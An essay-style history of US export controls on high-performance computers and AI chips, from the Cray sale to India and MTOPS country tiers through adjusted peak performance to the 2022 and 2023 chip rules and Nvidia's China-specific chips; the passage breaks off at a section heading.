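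Cray built a second computer, priced at $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in Washington argued for two years over how to keep India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up the purchase. By then the machine's technology was eleven years old and Cray could not find another buyer. It kept the computer at its Wisconsin factory and used it to test spare parts.

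India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param. Indian engineers linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers to work on a problem together. By March 1993 the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray intended for Bangalore, Auerbach reports, although the best Crays were still far ahead. Such comparisons tend to overstate how useful a machine like the Param is in practice, because many scientific problems are hard to divide among hundreds of processors. But it cost only $350,000, and its fourteen buyers included two research institutes in Russia.

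Americans disagreed about whether the policy had failed. A Cray executive complained that the government had "essentially created competition" for American firms. Gary Milhollin, who ran a group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Milhollin had a point, since India spent up to three years developing the Param. But India had accepted limits on how it used the Cray, whereas the United States had no say over the Param, which India could use even in its nuclear programme.

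### The security safeguard plan

The Commerce Department later turned such conditions into a standard document, the security safeguard plan. The buyer signed it, and the exporter submitted it as part of the licence process. The standard version was for buyers in a group of countries called Tier 3, which included China. Under the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the buyer promised to do the following:

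1. Use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved. The plan ruled out work on nuclear explosives, on chemical or biological weapons, and on missiles or drones that could deliver them. It also ruled out unauthorised national security work and certain nuclear plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
2. Obtain permission before sending the computer abroad, passing it to another user in the same country or making it faster.
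3. Keep the machine in a secure building and run software that admitted only authorised people, detected attempted break-ins, limited each person's use and kept logs.
4. Appoint security staff to monitor the system around the clock, vet every user, inspect programs when necessary and remove any that broke the conditions. They also had to change passwords often and at unpredictable intervals.
5. Keep at least two years of usage records.
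6. Deny access to nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria unless the US government had agreed. Commercial buyers only had to stop them from programming the machine.
7. Block remote "computational access" unless BIS had authorised it. If it had, the buyer had to keep an audit trail of all users.
8. Report any suspected security breach to the exporter immediately.
9. Admit American inspectors at short notice and let them examine the programs, the logs and the list of users.

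Computational access meant the ability to create, load or run a program. It did not include retrieving stored data or sending transactions to an approved program. A researcher submitting code from another city had computational access, while a bank clerk entering payments over the same line did not. The definition let BIS leave ordinary business traffic alone and concentrate on people who could choose what the computer calculated.

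Exporters had to declare remote users in every licence application, with their locations and the access they would have, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. If a university in Beijing bought an American supercomputer and wanted to let a laboratory in Shanghai run its own programs on it, BIS could require a safeguard plan addendum for the Shanghai site, normally signed by someone responsible for that site. If a retail chain bought the same machine and its branches used only stock-control software, one signature from head office would be enough.

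The Beijing university would probably also need its own government to certify the plan, as would a military buyer or the buyer of an especially fast machine. The university would take the signed plan to the right Chinese agency, which would certify it and give it to the American embassy. The exporter could help with the arrangements but could not handle the document. About 90 per cent of licences for Tier 3 countries used the standard plan, which was easier for buyers.

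These plans depended heavily on the buyer's honesty. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) describes CoCom's controls as assuming that Soviet agencies would try to divert technology and relying very little on Soviet cooperation. A safeguard plan, by contrast, made the buyer's own employees responsible for vetting users and checking programs. American inspectors could examine their work later, but mainly through records the same employees had kept.

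The rules on remote use were conditions on the sale of a particular computer, which BIS could impose because the sale needed a licence. BIS kept the safeguard plan when it reorganised its computer rules in April 2006, but still tied it to a licence. The rules gave BIS no general power over people who rented time on a machine in the United States, and in 2009 it advised that providing computing power over a network was not in itself an export.

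### Few machines and known users

Supervision on this scale was possible because supercomputers were rare. In 1985 the U.S. Department of State counted 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States. Officials knew how many belonged to universities, government sites and private owners. Only two of the privately owned machines in the United States could be rented by any customer. Most of the others each served a single organisation, whose managers could find out who had an account and what work each person did.

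The manufacturers also stayed involved after the sale because their customers needed spare parts and skilled maintenance. A company engineer repairing a machine could see where it was and who was using it. Even so, the Ellsworth task force advised Washington to approve as few computers as possible because of safeguards, and to keep those computers small. Each computer approved this way required years of visits and reports.

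As fast computers became more common, this kind of attention became harder to justify. A licensing threshold of 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) ended many safeguard plans. BIS also had to watch for buyers who combined machines. Under its guidance, a buyer that had a 69,000-MTOPS computer and wanted to add 140,000 MTOPS had to apply for a licence for the combined 209,000-MTOPS system. That worked when the buyer needed a licence for the new equipment, but India had built the Param from small, readily available computers, and no American official had a right to see its logs.

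## Speed limits and country tiers for supercomputers, 1995 to 2006

When CoCom ended in March 1994, the United States lost its veto over its allies' computer sales, and the Wassenaar Arrangement did not restore it. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, called the arrangement "quite weak" compared with CoCom. He thought it might force Washington to choose between strict controls that reduced American firms' sales and looser ones that weakened security.

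By 1998 at least 31 of the 33 members wanted to stop controlling computers below 4,000 MTOPS, according to the US Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*, but the United States objected. MTOPS measures a theoretical maximum speed that engineers calculate from a computer's design, so a real program may run much more slowly.

The United States needed only Japan's agreement to set export controls on the fastest machines. At first the two governments controlled about ten models by name (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995, *Building on the Basics*). In 1991 they switched to a limit of 195 MTOPS. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit. By early 1994 it covered desktop workstations, and the two governments raised it to 1,500 MTOPS.

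### Four groups of countries

In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced a new system of export controls on computers, which took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers by risk, an idea American officials revived for AI chips in 2025.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
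| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons work; above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, with refusal likely |

In tier 3 the rule depended on the buyer as well as the machine. An American firm could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence, but it needed one to sell the same computer to a Chinese missile institute. The firm had to work out for itself which kind of customer it had. This also made violations harder to prosecute, because the government had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was doing military or weapons work. Under the old rules, proof that the firm had shipped without a licence was usually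 enough.

Raising the limit could help a particular sale win approval. In October 1995 experts from five agencies voted against selling a 2,625-MTOPS Cray to Israel's defence ministry, because Americans could not inspect the secret site where it was going. Once the limit rose to 7,000 MTOPS, the machine no longer counted as a supercomputer or needed a security safeguard plan. Officials approved the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

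### The reasoning behind the limits

The administration relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers make sense only under three conditions. Some problems of great importance to national security must require such computers. Some countries of concern must have the scientists and armed forces to pursue those problems. And it must be possible to control the computers, which is easier when a few firms make small numbers of large machines.

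From these premises they derived a range within which a limit could work. The bottom is the speed of the fastest computers that governments cannot realistically keep from a determined buyer, because manufacturers make them in large numbers and many dealers sell them. A limit below that speed burdens exporters and stops hardly anyone. The top is the speed at which important military uses begin, since a higher limit would allow exports of machines fast enough for them. If ordinary computers become fast enough for those uses, the range disappears and no limit makes sense.

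In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research programs started at around 7,000, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at around 10,000. A limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers fitted these figures, but they expected the bottom of the range to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. On that forecast, ordinary computers would be fast enough for the first group within about two years and for much of the second by the end of the decade. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year.

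The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was below the range from the start. Exporters needed permission to sell these buyers machines that, if the study was right, the buyers could probably get another way.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticized the study's method in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO found no adequate evidence in the study that the machines were too widely available to control, or that the government lacked the resources to control them. Nobody had estimated what resources would be needed. The study also did not assess whether countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes, which was part of its assignment.

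Goodman acknowledged that the government's data were too poor for that assessment. The team had only about three months, and it conjectured that most military uses were already possible, or soon would be, on machines whose export could not be controlled. The responsible Defense Department official told GAO that his department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one.

The auditors' criticism weakens the military part of the argument more than the commercial part. In July 1999 the White House concluded that computers up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control. That was about two years later than the study had predicted, but the trend it described was correct.

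Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject in 1998 with Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. Fast computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting harder to find any that strongly met all three conditions. They had asked the government which countries could use such machines productively, and for what, but received few answers.

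### American computers in weapons laboratories

In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons programme. Diamond reports in *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* that four came from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM, with speeds of 4,400 to 10,000 MTOPS. The buyers had said they wanted to model soil and water pollution.

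Silicon Graphics said it had not realised that its customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. Johnston notes that the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and that a Commerce Department directory of Russian military facilities listed the institute. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a second Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

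Gary Milhollin, the campaigner who had defended the refusal to sell India a second Cray, told Congress that the administration had created a "dishonor system", in which exporters profited by not looking closely at their customers. He also pointed out that the US government probably knew about the Russian sales only because Mikhailov had boasted about them.

A Chinese case showed how little an honest exporter might learn about a computer's final buyer. In December 1996 a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery the machine changed hands again and went to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which the dealer described as a college under the education ministry. When American officials asked, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It later said that the institute did not exist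 and that the real buyer was a company connected to the military. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

These cases were a small part of the trade. From January 1996 to March 1997, American firms exported 1,100 high-performance computers worth more than $550 million, including 46 to China and eight to Russia.

### The law of 1997

Congress responded by taking some of the decision away from exporters. The House voted 332 to 88 to require government approval for every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Senate rejected a similar proposal, and the two chambers compromised on advance notice. Clinton signed the compromise into law on 18 November 1997, despite his administration's objections. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* prints the text. The project, which Milhollin ran, had also proposed the original measure.

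Under the law, a firm that wanted to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any buyer in tier 3 had to notify the Commerce Department. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the arms control agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the firm had to apply for a licence. If none objected, the firm could ship the computer without one. Commerce had to check every such machine after delivery and explain to Congress any check it missed.

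The law also let the President raise the speed that triggered a notice only after he sent Congress a justification and waited 180 days. He could not remove China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan from the list of countries.

Clinton's national security adviser warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The warning looked exaggerated at the time because William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had testified that only about two computers a week would need a notice. But exports grew quickly, and expected licence-free shipments to China alone came to 434 machines for the first three quarters of 1998, or about eleven a week. Reinsch had predicted that faster computers would soon make the provision absurd.

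The notices also provided limited information. A Defense Department study in November 1998 found that reviewers who had no information about a buyer assumed the buyer was legitimate. Customers could also get around a limit by buying a slower computer and speeding it up later. According to reports in June 1997, Chinese buyers had bought machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards that took them well past 2,000.

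### One check in China

A US House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox examined what happened to American high-performance computers in China. It estimated that China might have received 603 of them since 1996, about 77 per cent of which were below 4,000 MTOPS. By 12 November 1998 the Commerce Department had completed one check on a computer in China under the new law, and another was pending.

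China had refused such checks since the early 1980s, citing national sovereignty. In June 1998 it agreed to them, but on terms that the committee called "wholly inadequate". China regarded American requests as non-binding, and one of its ministries would carry out any inspection. American officials could attend only by invitation, and nobody could inspect a machine more than six months after it arrived. A Commerce official told the committee that an American attaché was present at the checks, but China still decided whether to hold one.

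Most of the computers fell outside the agreement. It did not cover machines that had arrived before 26 June 1998, or those between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that civilian buyers obtained without a licence. The second group made up most of the trade. Reinsch hoped to bring more machines under the agreement by having exporters obtain certificates from the Chinese government, but the office that would issue them reportedly had a staff of five.

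Completed checks also proved little. The American officials who made these visits around the world had no special computer training and could do little more than confirm that the machine was there. Finding out what it had calculated would have required analysing its internal records. The Commerce Department told GAO that it no longer reviewed computer logs and had made no short-notice visits.

The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but it is less clear how much American machines helped. The committee considered computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional models of a warhead, though it admitted that their precise value was uncertain. Complete three-dimensional models needed a million MTOPS or more. The fastest American computers sold to China by then, two machines licensed in 1998, ran at about 10,000 MTOPS.

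### Six limits in just over six years

In 1991 a computer rated at 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer, but by 1997 an ordinary desktop with a 200-megahertz Pentium chip reached about 200 MTOPS. Improvements in computers also made the tier 3 limits outdated, and the administration raised them repeatedly from 1999.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 | Ordinary products that officials cited |
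|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS | Computers expected on the open market by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Single chips above 2,000 MTOPS, due within months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | New mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS, due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Widely available computers, including clusters of PCs |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Computers with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

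The White House explained the first of these increases in a fact sheet of 1 July 1999, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later kept among its guidance for exporters. Besides citing the spread of fast chips, the White House said the national security agencies had decided that no definite speed separated militarily useful computers from the rest. This undercut the Stanford method, because without such a speed the range had no upper bound, and officials could only set limits by following the market.

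The speed limits closely followed the computer market. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. That month the administration raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, just above the speed of a computer that manufacturers expected to sell widely within months. Intelligence about future military needs played little part in the decision. The increase also ended the separate, lower limit for military buyers. In January 2001 the administration moved every tier 2 country into tier 1.

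In July 1999 the administration could raise the civilian licence limit at once, but because of the 180-day wait, sales above 2,000 MTOPS still required a notice until early 2000. By then manufacturers planned to sell single chips faster than that, so for a time a computer with one ordinary processor might have needed a ten-day review.

Congress had also required the President to list every military use that a higher limit would permit and assess the effect on national security. GAO compared the President's August 2000 report with the 1998 Stanford study. The study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the President's report covered 22 and did not assess the effect of any of them. In a later *Export Controls* report, GAO made similar complaints about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

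### Clusters and the failure of MTOPS

Officials could keep raising the limit as chips got faster. Clusters of linked computers, like India's Param, were a harder problem, because each computer could be far below the limit while the cluster was far above it. For example, twenty machines of 3,500 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical speed of 70,000 MTOPS.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that when the administration set the limit at 28,000, people had already built clusters that fast from readily available parts. The report illustrated this with a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. The Commerce and Defense departments largely agreed, but they rejected GAO's proposal for an expert panel on alternatives.

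As with the Param, a cluster's combined rating overstated what it could do. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. A 1995 technical assessment for the Pentagon estimated that a cluster of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS might do the work of a single 20,000-MTOPS machine on some problems, after six months to a year of programming. So the old limits probably still delayed some buyers, but the delay was shrinking as software improved.

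MTOPS was also becoming a poor guide to single computers. The rating depended mostly on the processor's clock speed. It ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory and how well the parts of the machine communicated. A committee of industry and government experts that advised the Commerce Department looked at three replacements:

- Officials could count processors, but computer makers did not agree on what counted as one.
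- They could measure power use relative to the size of the box, but two equally fast computers could then get different ratings because one had a bigger case.
- They could time the machine on a standard test program, but the result would change with the customer's operating system.

None of the three would have solved the problem of clusters. Other experts suggested attaching monitoring devices to exported computers, but a buyer could tamper with the devices, and they still could not show what a program was for. Another idea was to raise the limit to whatever speed a cluster could reach, which would have removed the inconsistency by ending controls on most of the machines then covered.

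### Adjusted peak performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new measure, adjusted peak performance, and all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it. The United States adopted it in its own rules on 24 April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS had come to overstate the power of machines built from ordinary processors, compared with true vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which suits many scientific problems.

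The new formula adds up the contributions of a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the maximum number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications a processor can do per second, in trillions (teraflops). W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, because vector machines generally get closer to their theoretical speed on real work. The result is measured in weighted teraflops. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at less precise calculations. Total processing performance (TPP), the later measure for AI chips, also counts less precise calculations.

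Suppose a supercomputer has 500 ordinary processors, each of which can do 12 billion operations a second. Together they can do 6 trillion, or 6 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3, the weight for ordinary processors, gives 1.8 weighted teraflops. With vector processors of the same speed, the result would be 5.4. In the measure's early years the limit was 0.75, so both machines would have been above it.

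The sum applies only if specially designed hardware connects the processors. If the owner puts the same 500 ordinary processors into four-processor servers and joins them with Ethernet, the standard office network, only the fastest server counts. The rating is 4 × 0.012 × 0.3, or 0.0144 weighted teraflops, and it stays the same however many servers the owner adds.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Cray XT3 with 1,024 AMD Opteron processors rates about 1.6 weighted teraflops, while a cluster of four-processor servers with Opterons of the same speed rates 0.00624, however many servers it has. The Cray's network makes it better at problems whose parts must constantly exchange data, but a large cluster could match it on work that divides easily.

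The bureau's guide says the new formula restored the controls' credibility by concentrating them on special-order machines. The controls became easier to enforce, since few firms made such machines and each sale was visible. But officials achieved this by no longer counting clusters linked by ordinary networks. A laboratory in China or India could buy standard servers without a licence and link as many as it could afford, unless the seller knew of a forbidden use or the buyer was on a blacklist.

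## The US chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Under the 2006 formula, American officials could keep ordinary processors out of a Chinese supercomputer only by warning the seller about a forbidden use or putting the buyer on the Entity List. From 2014 they used both methods against particular buyers. In October 2022 they began requiring a licence for every sale of the fastest AI chips to China, whoever the buyer was.

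### Intel, the supercomputer centres and Huawei

In early 2015 the world's fastest publicly known computer was China's Tianhe-2. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, had built it with Intel processors. According to The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), the Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel applied, and the department refused. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* reports that the Chinese had planned to double Tianhe-2's peak speed to 110 petaflops during 2015, using the same kinds of Intel parts. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

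In February 2015 the US government put the university on the Entity List, along with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It did so because officials believed that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, both with American processors, were being used for work on nuclear explosives, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Officials would review licence applications for the four Chinese organisations case by case, so on paper this was not a complete ban. The same notice set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates.

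The Register predicted that the ban would push the Chinese government to spend more on its own processors. It also quoted Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, who had argued inside the government against strict MTOPS limits. Hayden thought the health of the American computer industry mattered more than a speed advantage over any one country.

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, faults the 2015 ban for a different reason. Direct sales to the university ended, but shell companies kept buying the banned Intel chips for it, and it used them to build new supercomputers. If that is right, the ban failed to cut off the university's supply, so the university did not need Chinese substitutes.

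In June 2019 American officials listed five more organisations working on exascale computers, which do a billion billion calculations a second. In April 2021 they listed another seven (Federal Register, 2021). Four were supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and the other three designed chips, among them Phytium of Tianjin.

Chip designers are hard to stop with a blacklist because they need a factory more than they need American goods, and the best factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. BIS had already run into this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. After the US government blacklisted Huawei in May 2019, the company's subsidiary HiSilicon kept designing chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could keep making them because they contained too little American content to fall under the EAR.

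In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Every advanced factory used such equipment, including TSMC's, so TSMC now needed a licence to fill orders from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip designer. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies until August 2020, when BIS extended the rule to any foreign-made chips covered by the American equipment test if the seller knew that Huawei was a party to the sale or that the chips would go into Huawei's products. The measures showed that the United States could cut off a Chinese chip designer without owning the factories. CSIS writes that they devastated HiSilicon and forced it out of the market for several years.

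### The rule of 7 October 2022

In early September 2022, news broke that the Commerce Department had written to two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, telling them to get licences before selling their best AI chips to China. That month Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. He said it had previously used a sliding scale that aimed to keep it a couple of generations ahead.

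The two aims lead to different limits. Under a sliding scale, officials raise the limit as chips improve, as they did six times with MTOPS. If they want the largest possible lead, they leave the limit unchanged, and the gap between what China and everyone else may buy grows with each new chip.

The rule followed on 7 October. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it believed China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. The Bureau also cited China's announced plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment.

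A chip fell under the new control if it passed two thresholds at once:

- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Traffic with ordinary working memory did not count.

Multiplying by the number of bits puts arithmetic at different precisions on one scale. AI programs often work with short, imprecise numbers, and a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. So 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. Adjusted peak performance would have left out both, because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic.

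Officials added the second threshold because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. According to CSIS, they wanted to restrict data-centre chips but not equally fast chips for game consoles. Nvidia's A100, then its most common chip for AI, scored 4,992 on the first test, and its links to other Nvidia chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Sales of these chips to anyone in China now needed a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial. This applied to an American company running a data centre in China as well as to a Chinese weapons laboratory. BIS expected 1,600 more licence applications a year. Owners could still get repairs and software updates for chips they had bought lawfully.

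The rule also applied the Huawei method more widely. A foreign factory that used American technology could no longer make chips above the thresholds for Chinese customers without a licence. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the restriction covered far more foreign-made goods than these chips. They included the supercomputing centres, Phytium, and surveillance and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts that depend on American technology are made abroad, so ordinary export controls would miss them.

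### Supercomputers as an end use

A buyer could still build a supercomputer from chips below the thresholds, so BIS added an end-use control. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A supplier who knew that certain chips or computers would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, however slow each item was. One company complained that this could apply to an ordinary laptop. The control also covered parts for operating, maintaining and repairing the machine, and suppliers could not use the licence exception for repairs.

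Unlike the 2006 formula, this definition counted whole clusters. BIS later confirmed that a typical supercomputer might use Ethernet, and that only computers linked over long distances through the internet fell outside the definition. About 1,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the successor to the A100, can reach 100 petaflops, so the definition covers many AI data centres as well as scientific machines.

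The control on supercomputers is harder to apply than the one on chips. A commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it with parts from other suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that exporters had to evaluate the information that reached them in the normal course of business, and that it would keep adding supercomputer organisations to the Entity List. This meant relying again on naming buyers, which had worked poorly since 2015.

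### The A800 and the H800

The rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could make a chip legal to export by bringing it below one of them. It sold China a version of the A100 called the A800, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second, and a version of the H100 called the H800. Published figures for the H800's links range from 300 to 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100.

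Nvidia did not reduce the speed of AI calculations. The A800 still scored 4,992, and the H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Slower links make the chips wait longer for one another's results, but programmers can shorten the wait by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a leading model on H800s. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the control had "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

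CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later review of the Biden administration's controls, finds that officials designing the 2022 test underestimated how much a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied too heavily on link speed. The review adds that manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could raise later. The second method looks doubtful, since the rule covered chips that "are programmable to have" the higher speed. Understating the speed was more plausible, because exporters took the figure from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Nvidia didn't need either method, since its slower chips complied openly.

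### Two new measures

BIS released its fix in October 2023, and most of it took effect on 17 November. The new test for chips replaces the threshold for link speed with two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The National Law Review notes that the threshold is gone, although BIS mistakenly said in one reply to commenters that it had kept it.

TPP is a clearer version of the 2022 score. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. The old rule also used the bit length of a calculation's longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the result in 32 bits, so an exporter could calculate two scores for the same chip, one double the other. The new definition counts only multiply-accumulates, which make up most of the computation in AI. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C).

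TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip has several kinds of processing unit, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

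Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. It excludes the stacks of memory beside the processor.

BIS introduced the second measure to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. For example, a chip of 800 square millimetres with a TPP of 8,000 is well over the limit of 4,800. If a designer divides it into four chips of 200 square millimetres, each has a TPP of 2,000, which is under the limit. But each still has a density of 10, so a density limit catches the small chips as well as the large one.

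The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the measures in two tiers. For a chip designed or marketed for data centres, they worked as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |
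| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS and a 25-day review |

For chips in the lower tier, an exporter could notify officials and ship without a licence if they raised no objection within 25 days, unless the buyer was military. Chips for games and other consumer uses were exempt below a total processing performance of 4,800, whatever their performance density, and needed only the notice above that level.

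The 2023 rule kept the limit of 4,800 and extended controls to slower chips only if their performance density was high enough. CSIS overstates the change when it describes it as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

### The H100 and the H20

The H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises about twice that speed for data in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule excludes such figures. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the TPP is almost the same. The die measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The TPP and the density are both more than three times the limits in the upper tier.

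After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It does 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, with much of its processing capacity switched off, so the performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

These figures put the H20 just outside the lower tier. Its TPP is below 2,400, so the first condition for a notice does not apply. The second does not apply either, because the TPP is above 1,600 but the density is below 3.2. Nvidia could have sold China a chip almost twice as fast if it had been willing to notify BIS and risk an objection, but it chose a design it could sell without contacting the bureau.

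The chip needed its large die because, at a TPP of 2,368, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres reaches the density limit of 3.2. A chip with the H100's density would have needed only about 122 square millimetres for the same TPP, but the upper tier would have covered it. In effect, the density limit made Nvidia use nearly seven times as much silicon for each unit of computing it sold to China. This raises the cost of building a large system from permitted chips but does not prevent anyone from building one.

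| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 300 to 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

Nvidia had slowed the H800's links but not its arithmetic. For the H20 it slowed the arithmetic instead and restored the links to full speed, because BIS no longer measured them. BIS did not measure memory either. The H20 reads from its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the original H100 at 3.35. Memory speed matters a great deal when people use a finished model, because the chip has to fetch a large part of the model from memory for each new piece of text, and may spend more time fetching than calculating.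 The H20, with 15 per cent of the H100's score, is therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for running models.

CSIS reports that BIS banned sales of most modern high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The ban kept the memory from Chinese chip designers, but Nvidia could still sell it to China inside its H20 chip.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to make it useful for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The H20 closely fits that description, but the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

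### More countries, and the buyer's headquarters

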